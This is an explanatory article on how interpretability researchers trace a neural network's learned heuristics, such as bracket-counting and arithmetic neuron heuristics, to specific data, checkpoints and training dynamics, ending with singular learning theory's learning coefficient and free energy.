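# Tracing a Model's Learned Heuristics to Their Origins in Training

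## Learned heuristics and the question of where they came from

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Instead of setting these numbers by hand, engineers use a training procedure that runs the program on examples and gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the desired answers. Engineers choose the examples and the procedure, but not the method the finished network uses to reach its answers, which is often different from the one they had in mind.

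One common outcome is a heuristic, a learned input-output pattern that gives right answers on most training inputs without implementing the rule that defines the task. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a case that McCoy and colleagues documented in 2019. Language models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they scored well on the standard datasets partly by using shortcuts based on sentence structure. They failed on test sentences for which those shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

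Tracing a heuristic to its origins means working out how training produced it. This draws on interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, and on research into how networks change during training.

### A task with two perfect solutions

A very small task isolates the problem. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the network design behind current language models) to label strings of round brackets as correctly nested or not. Correct nesting means the same as in arithmetic, where every closing bracket closes one that opened before it.

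For a string of length n, let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing brackets. We can use these counts to define two different tests.

- Equal-Count accepts the string if o(n) = c(n), that is, if the totals match.
- Nested accepts the string if o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The difference o(j) − c(j) is a running balance. Equal-Count depends only on its final value, while Nested also requires that it never drop below zero.

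| String | Running balance | Equal-Count | Nested | Kind present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accepts | accepts | yes |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | rejects | rejects | yes |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | accepts | rejects | no |

The string `))((` passes Equal-Count because it has two brackets of each kind, but it fails Nested because it starts with a closing bracket that has nothing to close. Every string that passes Nested also passes Equal-Count.

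Li and colleagues left out of the training data every string that, like `))((`, has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested. Half of their training strings pass both the counting and nesting tests and half fail both, so a network that counts and a network that checks nesting are both correct on all of them. The omitted strings make up most of those with equal counts. Of the 16 possible strings of length four, six have equal counts, and four of those are wrongly nested. At length 40, the longest in the study, only one equal-count string in 21 is properly nested.

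Li and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 of the excluded strings to find out which solution it had reached. A network that rejects them all behaves as Nested prescribes, and one that accepts them all is counting. Both kinds of network appeared, sometimes from runs that differed only in their random seed.

Li and colleagues call Equal-Count a rule rather than a heuristic. They reserve "heuristic" for First-Symbol, a cruder pattern that accepts any string beginning with an opening bracket and so gets half of the negative training examples wrong. Their usage is reasonable, because the training procedure uses only labelled strings, and nothing in them marks nesting as the intended test. Equal-Count is a heuristic only relative to the task as people describe it, which is to decide whether the brackets nest, but that is the sense that matters when somebody relies on the network.

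### What training does to the parameters

The loss is a single number for how badly a network's outputs fit the data. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If it gives "correctly nested" a probability of 0.9 on `(())`, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5, a coin flip, it is about 0.69. Averaging over n training examples gives

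L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

where w is the full list of parameters, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its label. The transformers in the bracket study had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters.

Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. The gradient records, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, and each update takes a small step the opposite way:

w_new = w_old − η × gradient.

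The step size η is the learning rate, which was 0.0001 in the bracket study. In practice each update uses only a small batch of examples, so the order of the examples affects the path the parameters take. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure with a fixed starting point, data order and settings.

Counting and nesting give every training string the same label, so both can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the loss does not favor either. Which one a run learns must depend on the starting parameters, the data order, the network's architecture, or how easily gradient descent finds each solution.

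A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's parameters at one point in training. With a checkpoint from step 10,000, a researcher can feed in `))((` after the run has ended and see how the network would have labelled it at that step.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian gives its curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by two parameters, a and b, and have the loss (ab − 1)² because it should return 1 when given 1. At a = b = 1, the network fits perfectly and all four entries of the Hessian are 2. The loss then has curvature 4 in the direction where a and b rise together and curvature 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The second curvature is 0 because other values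 with the same product, such as a = 2 and b = ½, fit equally well.

Real networks have a great many such flat directions. Wang and Murfet (2026) stress in *Patterning* that many parameter settings of a deep network can give the same function, which violates an assumption behind much of classical statistics.

Some of the theory also needs the posterior, an idea from Bayesian statistics. The posterior is the probability distribution over parameter settings after one has seen the data. Seven heads in ten tosses of a coin leave a broad spread of plausible biases around 0.7, while 700 heads in 1,000 tosses leave a narrow one. For a network the spread runs over whole settings of w, and each setting gets weight in proportion to

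φ(w) × exp(−n L(w)),

where φ(w) is its weight before any data. Ordinary training does not compute this distribution; it stops at one setting. Wang and Murfet treat the idea that gradient descent tends to end up where the posterior puts its weight as a hypothesis with some support, not as a theorem.

### Looking inside the network

A transformer reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single brackets in the bracket task. It keeps a vector of numbers for each position and updates that vector at each layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head computes a "query" for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" for that position and each one before it. It compares the query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's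 vector. The bracket classifier's label comes from a marker at the end of the string, so the weights at that marker show which brackets contribute most directly to the label.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where the head raises the probability of "sat". The head does the same for repeated sequences of random tokens, so it can't be relying on a memorised table of common phrases.

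The induction head needs a second head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The position holding "sat" then also carries the information "came after cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the position carrying that information, which is "sat". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because, before the copying step, "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common for a head to match.

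The two heads form a circuit, a set of model components that jointly carry out an identifiable computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit more formally as part of a graph of the model's whole computation, in which the nodes are components (or the features they represent) and the edges are information flow. Researchers interested in origins also often study induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form within a short window early in training, at the same time as the model gets sharply better at using earlier context.

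To check whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means they remove its output and see what changes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated the induction heads that copy single tokens. The models then paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Verbatim copying evidently depended on those heads, while a different mechanism carried the meaning. Researchers can also ablate training data by leaving out a class of strings and retraining the model.

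### Four questions about an origin

"Where did it come from?" runs together four questions that call for different evidence.

One question is when the heuristic formed. For a network that counts brackets, the answer is the stretch of training in which it goes from having no settled way of treating strings like `))((` to reliably accepting them. Checkpoints are the natural evidence for this.

Another question is which training data pushed the model towards its heuristic. A training string can favour counting over nesting even when both solutions label every string correctly, because it can constrain the parameters of one solution more strongly than those of the other. Wang and Murfet changed which solution training tends to reach by adding only strings on which the two agree.

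Another question is which updates, or steps in a particular training run, built the heuristic. This differs from asking which training examples built it, because a single example can take part in many updates. Li and colleagues went through 200,000 distinct training strings five times, so each string contributed to five updates, each time with different parameter values. A string that moved the network towards counting on the first pass could have done almost nothing on the fifth.

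The last question is why the model learned the heuristic instead of the alternative, and the answer need not involve any training example. In the bracket study, all the networks trained on the same strings. None of the one-layer networks learned Nested, whatever their seed and data order, while many two-layer networks came close to it. A good part of the explanation for the one-layer networks therefore lies in their design, and searching the training set would not have revealed it.

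Even the question of how data affected a model can mean two things. Biderman, Khan and colleagues separate methods that estimate an example's effect across hypothetical retrainings on reshuffled data from methods that estimate its effect on the model produced by one actual run. They complain that published work often confuses the two. Examples seen late in training tend to affect the final model more, so an example could have a large effect in one run and very little on average over all orderings.

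### What would have happened otherwise

Behind all four questions is a counterfactual idea of cause: had this data or this update been different, would the heuristic have formed?

In the bracket task, if the training set included strings like `))((` labeled "not nested", Equal-Count would make mistakes on them, its loss would rise, and gradient descent would push the network away from it. The absence of those strings is therefore a cause of some networks learning to count. It is not a complete explanation, because the same strings were missing from the runs that ended close to Nested.

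Other cases are harder for two reasons, the first of which is redundancy. Suppose that ten thousand similar strings all push a network towards counting. Removing any one of them has no visible effect, but removing all ten thousand might change the outcome, so it would be wrong to conclude that the strings played no part. Anyone posing a counterfactual has to specify how much data changes and what replaces it.

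The other difficulty is chance. If two runs can reach different solutions just because their seeds differ, a single retrained network that comes out differently proves little. Researchers can learn about one run by holding the starting point and data order fixed, or about the training set-up in general by retraining many times and comparing how often each solution appears.

### Why people ask

The most practical reason to trace a heuristic to its origin in training is to predict failures. An ordinary test set usually resembles the training data and shares its gaps. All 270 bracket networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but that accuracy doesn't show how any of them will treat `))((`. Someone who knows which strings were missing from training can look for failures on those strings.

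Another reason to trace a heuristic to its origin is to repair it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's underlying association unchanged. A developer who knew which data produced the association, and when, could try changing the data instead.

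People also want to know whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. A network that labels brackets correctly by checking how they nest deserves more trust than one that only counts them, even though both get the same ordinary scores. A model's training history can help with such judgements, if only by correcting a wrong impression. Biderman, Khan and colleagues mention neurons that respond to a single category of image, which once seemed a promising way to understand how image classifiers work. Later studies found that these neurons damaged performance and were left over from early training. Researchers disagree about how far a model's history can explain what it does now.

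### Open models with a public history

All of this requires access to the training run. For most well-known language models, outsiders get at best the final parameters, with no record of the training data or its order.

Pythia is the main exception and has become the standard set of models for studying origins. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released its 16 language models through EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At each size, one model was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each set of eight, all the models were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order. A released tool reconstructs the exact batch used for any training update.

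Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints. One holds the untrained network. Ten come from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, close together because a network changes fast at the start. The other 143 follow at intervals of 1,000 steps until the end of training. The largest number for any comparable family at the time was 30. Because 1,000 steps of Pythia's training cover about 2.1 billion tokens, the public checkpoints can only place a change within a window of that size. Narrowing it down further requires restarting training from the nearest earlier checkpoint and saving more often.

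Restarting also makes counterfactual experiments possible on realistic models. The Pythia team took checkpoints of models at four sizes and reran training on the last 7% of the tokens, keeping the text and its order the same except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often on WinoBias, a test that pairs pronouns with occupations, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Because everything else stayed the same, the pronouns must account for the difference, which a comparison between two separately collected datasets could not have shown.

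The experiment shows that pronouns in the data late in training can shift the bias, but not that the bias first formed then. It very likely formed earlier, since the restarted models already had it.

A second Pythia result shows why method matters even when the training data, its order and the checkpoints are all public. The Pythia team expected models to memorise text from late in training more readily than text from early on, but found that position made almost no difference. Biderman, Khan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Pythia, report that later studies with better methods reversed this finding and supported the original expectation.

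There are now other open model families, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and Barez and colleagues say such releases have made it possible to study training histories systematically. But open families are still a small part of the field. Pythia's largest model is small by 2026 standards, and the companies that build the strongest systems mostly do not release their training data or intermediate checkpoints.

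## Identifying a heuristic and dating its formation

Researchers have to show that a model uses a heuristic before they can say when it formed. A few wrong answers aren't enough evidence, because a model can make mistakes for many reasons. The procedure has four steps.

1. Write the suspected heuristic down as a predictor, meaning a function that gives, for any input, the output a model would produce if it followed the heuristic.
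2. Build inputs on which this predictor and the intended rule disagree, and check which of the two the model's outputs match.
3. Intervene inside the model. If certain components carry out the heuristic, removing them should change the outputs on the inputs where the heuristic applies, and change them more than removing other components does.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at earlier checkpoints.

For the bracket classifier, the predictor is Equal-Count, the disagreement inputs are strings like `))((`, and the components to remove are attention heads. Step 2 gives behavioural evidence and step 3 gives mechanistic evidence.

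Writing the predictor down lets researchers compare its labels with a network's on each string, so they don't mistake a similar average score for evidence that the network follows the heuristic. About 55% of the disagreement strings that Li and colleagues used begin with a closing bracket, so a network that follows First-Symbol rejects about 55% of them. Some two- and three-layer networks also passed through scores near 55% during training, but string-by-string comparisons at the saved checkpoints showed that they were not following First-Symbol. Agreement on a thousand individual strings is much less likely to be a coincidence than a matching average score.

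Early checkpoints can also mislead. Near the start of training, the bracket networks tended to reject unfamiliar strings, which is also the correct answer for `))((` under Nested, so a network could appear to follow Nested without having learned to check nesting. Li and colleagues therefore disregarded checkpoints that scored below 99% on ordinary strings. They counted a network as settled only if it rejected at most 20% or at least 80% of the disagreement strings for almost all of the remaining run. Only 53% of the networks met that standard. Those that settled near Nested often did so long after mastering the ordinary strings.

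*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) runs the same tests on checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models, using prompts in which labels appear either twice or only once. Both models favoured a repeated label from the earliest checkpoint, and in the smaller model, removing sixteen attention heads eliminated that preference even at that checkpoint. The smaller model learned only later to withhold a label when none had repeated. It gave a label on 60 to 73% of those prompts at the first three checkpoints and on 3 to 17% at the last three, so the change happened between 315 and 839 billion training tokens. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested. Because a checkpoint that can't do the task can't show how the model does it, these results give no information about the order in which the two behaviours formed.

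### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of the whole procedure on large language models. It examines how four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

They used activation patching to find the relevant components. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component matters if this replacement lowers the probability of 158 and raises that of 38. A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks in each transformer layer that process one position at a time, produced the answer.

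An MLP is a collection of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

output = Σ aₙ vₙ,

where the activation aₙ is a number that depends on the input and vₙ is a fixed vector. When neuron n is active, it adds a multiple of vₙ, which raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. (A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. Over 16 layers that makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operators.

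Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. This neuron alone is a poor way to subtract because it doesn't distinguish 158 from 159. Other neurons respond to answers with a given remainder or digit pattern, or to prompts where the two numbers are equal. Each adds a little to the logit of the right answer, say 158, which ends up highest because many neurons contribute to it. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

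An algorithm assigned the labels. If 1,000 prompts fit a candidate pattern, such as "answer between 150 and 180", the algorithm takes the 1,000 prompts that activate the neuron most and computes the fraction that fit the pattern. For neurons that promote answers directly, it ranks prompts by the activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's vector gives to the correct answer. If the fraction is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label, and a neuron can get several. The algorithm gave at least one label to 91% of the important neurons.

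That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the algorithm tries many ranges, remainders and digit patterns on each neuron, and the researchers chose the list of types by looking at activation patterns and the threshold by estimating the errors by hand. The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all neurons with a given label lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, and lowered it less on prompts that did not fit. The researchers then, for each prompt, removed neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. So the labels predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

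Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why the method sometimes fails. When the model answered wrongly, the heuristic neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost than when it answered correctly. A shortage of heuristics was not the reason, because prompts with wrong answers had more applicable heuristic neurons on average.

### The same neurons at earlier checkpoints

For the fourth step, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B. They examined its final checkpoint, at step 143,000, and earlier ones every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the first at which the model did arithmetic reasonably well.

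The share of the final heuristic neurons that already had their final label grew gradually across checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would last to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, which is evidence against the model having first used another method and later replaced it.

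This is good evidence about how the set of heuristics develops after step 23,000, but it does not show when they first formed. They were already in use by that step, when the model had read about 48 billion tokens, roughly 16% of its training data. Earlier checkpoints are public, so the lack of evidence from before that step is due to the model's poor early accuracy.

Even the fully trained Pythia-6.9B does poorly on these prompts, correctly answering 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The ablations use only prompts that the model completes correctly, so for subtraction they cover only a small part of its behaviour.

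The neuron count also follows specific neurons, so if one stops detecting answers between 150 and 180 and another takes over, the count falls even though the model still has the heuristic. This may well happen. Biderman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tigges and colleagues in which high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes while the specific components did not. Counting neurons by type as well as by identity would distinguish a lost heuristic from one that has moved to other neurons.

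### What later work changed

Researchers still disagree about whether "bag of heuristics" is the right description. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the literature into work that finds algorithms and work that finds heuristics, and some of the disagreement is about the same models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number a approximately as a fixed linear transformation of

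[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The part with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers and so tracks the units digit. The whole shape is a kind of helix. The paper proposes that the models add by combining the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, much as moving a clock's hand four hours on from three brings it to seven. Patching the fitted helix into GPT-J restored correct answers almost as well as patching in the real internal state.

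Both accounts predict neurons that respond to every fifth answer, so finding one can't settle whether it is part of a general method for adding, as this account holds, or one item in the bag of heuristics. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests a similar reconciliation, in which heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits that each handle one digit position. A neuron for answers between 200 and 290, for example, might be tracking the hundreds digit. The evidence is a small exploratory analysis that the paper describes as preliminary.

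Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in the clock account that turns two helices into one, and they acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods working together. The helix for a + b also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The neurons important for arithmetic have been more stable across prompt formats than their labels. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. A shared core of neurons was important in all three formats. When Llama3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful format to the failed one fixed more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly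 the same set of labels in all three formats. Exact agreement is a strict test because a neuron can have several labels, and the average overlap between two formats was 0.75. Still, researchers who track labels across checkpoints should first measure how much the labels change when only the wording of the prompt does.

The dispute affects what the date refers to. If the neurons are separate heuristics, each has its own date. If they are parts of one algorithm, counting neurons shows when the parts formed, but the algorithm could have started working later, once enough of them were in place.

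### Same data, different solutions

Pythia-6.9B is a single training run, and the bracket study shows how much a finding can depend on which run is studied. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters during training. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five random starting points and three data orders, which gave 90 networks for each number of layers.

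| Layers | Accepted every disagreement string (Equal-Count) | Followed First-Symbol | Rejected at least 90% (close to Nested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The rest fell in between, and only three of the 270 rejected every string. Depth had the most visible effect, and Li and colleagues detected no effect from the number of heads. They also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the disagreement strings, so none had learned to count.

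Weight decay also affected which rule the networks learned, and its effect varied with depth. All the one-layer networks trained with it learned Equal-Count, whereas 18 of the 30 trained without it ended up following First-Symbol on the disagreement strings. In two-layer networks weight decay favoured Nested, and in three-layer networks it favoured Equal-Count. If weight decay selects the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler has to depend on the depth of the network.

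Chance explained much of the remaining variation. With every setting fixed, changing only the starting parameters or only the data order often moved the rejection rate by ten percentage points or more, and by over 90 in the most extreme case. The two had about equal influence.

A researcher who trains one network and finds that it counts has shown that the training set can produce counting, but not that it is likely to. A few more runs may not settle how likely it is, because if a set-up produces counting half the time, three runs in a row will all count one time in eight. A single run can only support a claim about that run, such as "this network began to count between these two checkpoints". Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons in four finished models, which suggests that the end state is common, but their timeline is based on one run.

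Biderman and colleagues complain that most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint. They also point out that averaging over seeds is a choice to treat the differences between them as noise. But the seed is part of the explanation for why one particular network counts.

### Scores that turn a slope into a jump

Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer, which is scored as correct only if every token is correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p¹⁰.

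| Probability per token (p) | Exact-match score (p¹⁰) | Log-probability of the answer (10 ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | −3.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | −1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.1 |

A plot of the middle column would look flat while p climbs from 0.5 to 0.7, then rise sharply. Yet nearly half of the improvement in log-probability comes before that rise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. The same arithmetic applies to a single model during training.

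Accuracy can hide gradual progress even when the answer is a single token. Accuracy on "226 − 68 =" is zero until the logit of 158 exceeds that of every other token, and then it is one. If the highest wrong logit stays at 8 while the correct one rises gradually from 5 to 9, the heuristics behind the correct answer have been strengthening throughout, but accuracy changes only when the correct logit passes 8. Averaging over many prompts smooths the curve somewhat, unless the correct answers all take the lead at about the same time. The rule for starting at step 23,000 in Pythia relied on accuracy, so it could have missed heuristics that were already raising the correct logits, but not enough to make them the highest.

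The remedy is to date the heuristic's formation with a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer or its margin over the most likely alternative. For the bracket task, this could be log p(accept) − log p(reject), averaged over strings like `))((`. A jump that also appears in the continuous measure is more likely to reflect an abrupt change in the network. Accuracy is still the right measure for estimating when users would have noticed the change.

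### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss

Averages can also hide real jumps. If a model learns each of a hundred skills abruptly but at a different time, the total loss is the sum of a hundred small steps and looks like a gentle slope. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for recovering the separate steps.

The method splits the loss in two ways at once, by training example and by direction of movement in parameter space. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss between two successive checkpoints is roughly

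(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b),

plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the parameters moved 0.1, that direction accounts for a drop of about 0.2. Adding up these changes over training gives one curve for every pair of example and direction. An algorithm then groups examples whose curves along a given direction have similar shapes, on the assumption that they depend on the same newly learned skill.

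There are infinitely many directions in parameter space to choose from. Kangaslahti and colleagues computed the Hessian at intervals during training, took the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and dropped any along which the average loss did not fall.

They tested this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits need a carry from the column to their right and others don't. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but didn't isolate carrying. Only 51% of the examples in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, where the total loss had flattened out, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. The 97% comes from the purest of many groups, and POLCA forms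 groups separately for each direction, so it has more chances to produce a pure one. But 90% of the examples in a group along one of the top two directions also involved a carry, which is harder to attribute to chance.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Here nobody knew the skills in advance, and Kangaslahti and colleagues named the groups partly by reading examples from them.

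When a researcher already has a heuristic in mind, it is easier to plot the loss separately for the relevant inputs. A model that ignores carries will have a high loss on additions with a carry, however low its average loss is. The bracket task requires separate measurement because the training data contains no strings on which counting and nesting give different answers, so the training loss cannot show a switch from counting to nesting on those strings. POLCA is more useful when nobody knows which skills to look for, but it needs frequent measurements. Kangaslahti and colleagues took one every 20 steps, while most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

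### Information that a model holds but does not use

Another popular way to date a heuristic is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer to a sum, and found that in Llama3-8B the probes succeeded only at the final position and only from layer 16 on. From this they knew where to look for the neurons that produced the answer, but not which neurons those were, because a probe succeeds whenever the information is present, whether or not anything later in the model depends on it.

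The bracket networks illustrate the difference, although the evidence comes from attention patterns and not from trained probes. In some networks, Li and colleagues found attention heads that distinguish positions where the running balance is negative from other positions. Nested requires this information. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had such a head on ordinary strings, 96% went on to reject most of the disagreement strings.

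Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks whose heads consistently favoured the negative positions got worse at rejecting strings like `))((`, as expected. But networks with a second kind of head, which switched between negative and non-negative positions depending on how the string ended, got better at rejecting them. These heads were a reliable sign that a network had learned something close to Nested, even though they made it worse at rejecting such strings. Their first appearance would therefore date a side effect rather than the formation of Nested.

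Running an ablation alongside the probe at each checkpoint addresses this problem. Course material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends tracking both, because probe accuracy shows when information becomes readable and the ablation effect shows when a component becomes necessary. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this kind of ablation on a fully trained model, GPT-J. Deleting the helix from its internal state hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire state at that point.

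The choice of inputs for the ablation also matters. Flattening the attention in the bracket networks reduced their accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% but had large effects on the disagreement strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks, with a correlation of 0.24. A researcher who tested only on ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

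A probe can succeed by picking up on particular words instead of the property it is meant to detect. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which follows OLMo models through training, lists three standard controls for this problem: testing on words the probe has not seen, testing on paraphrases, and swapping in misleading words. Even a sound probe does not show what the model does with the information. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models can learn similar representations of numbers but still differ fundamentally in their functional structure.

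## How singular learning theory explains which solution is learned

The training loss can't explain why some bracket networks learned to count and others came close to checking nesting, because both solutions fit the training strings equally well. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, is an attempt to work out what else matters. Its central idea is that, between two solutions with the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with more nearby parameter settings that do almost as well.

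Watanabe's results are theorems about the posterior, so using them to explain a trained network relies on the hypothesis that gradient descent ends up roughly where the posterior is concentrated. Much of the debate about the theory concerns that hypothesis.

### Why neural networks are singular

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two conditions for a statistical model to be regular. Different parameter settings must produce different predictions, so that a single setting is best, and the loss must curve upwards in every direction around that setting. A model that fails either condition is singular.

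Classical statistical theory assumes that different parameters give different functions and that the Fisher information matrix is invertible. Neural networks violate both assumptions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. If the weights leading out of a neuron are all zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the function, so the matrix is not invertible there. The toy loss (ab − 1)² is also singular, because a and b can vary without changing the loss as long as their product stays fixed.

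In classical statistics, a regular model with d parameters has a complexity penalty of (d/2) ln n after n examples. Two networks of the same design have the same d, so this penalty is the same for both, even if one counts brackets and the other checks nesting. Watanabe proved that in a singular model a different number, λ, replaces d/2. The value of λ can differ between solutions in the same network.

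### Volume near a solution

To define λ, take a solution and a small region around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings in that region whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss, with each setting weighted by its prior probability. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the simplest cases m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and the volume is just a constant times ε^λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient (LLC) when it describes the neighbourhood of one particular solution.

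Three small losses show how this works.

| Loss | Settings with loss at most ε | Volume | λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² | u between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | u between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (u + v)² | a strip along the line v = −u | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |

When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for u² shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while the interval for u⁴ shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2. This slower shrinkage gives u⁴ a lower λ. The loss (u + v)² has two parameters, but it depends only on their sum, so its λ is the same as for u². Levine also works through a²b², whose best settings form two crossing lines. The volume of settings with loss below ε shrinks as ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ is again 1/2 but m is 2.

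λ measures the rate at which the valley around a solution narrows as ε shrinks, not the valley's width. The loss 100u² has an interval ten times narrower than that of u² at every ε, but λ is 1/2 for both. Wang and Murfet equivalently define λ as the number of bits needed to pick out, from the settings within ε of the best loss, those within ε/2. This is half a bit for u² and a quarter of a bit for u⁴.

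### From volume to free energy

A region's posterior weight is proportional to the integral of exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) over that region, where φ is the prior. The region's free energy F is minus the log of this integral, so regions with lower free energy have more posterior weight.

The link with λ comes from asking which settings contribute to the integral. Let L* be the solution's own loss. A setting with excess loss L − L* contributes in proportion to exp(−nL*) × exp(−n(L − L*)). The second factor is close to 1 when the excess is well below 1/n and close to 0 when the excess is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL*) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the best loss, which is V(1/n), or about c × n^(−λ). Taking minus the log gives

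F ≈ nL* + λ log n.

We can check the formula exactly for the loss u². The integral of exp(−nu²) over all u is √(π/n), and its negative log is ½ log n minus a constant, which matches the formula.

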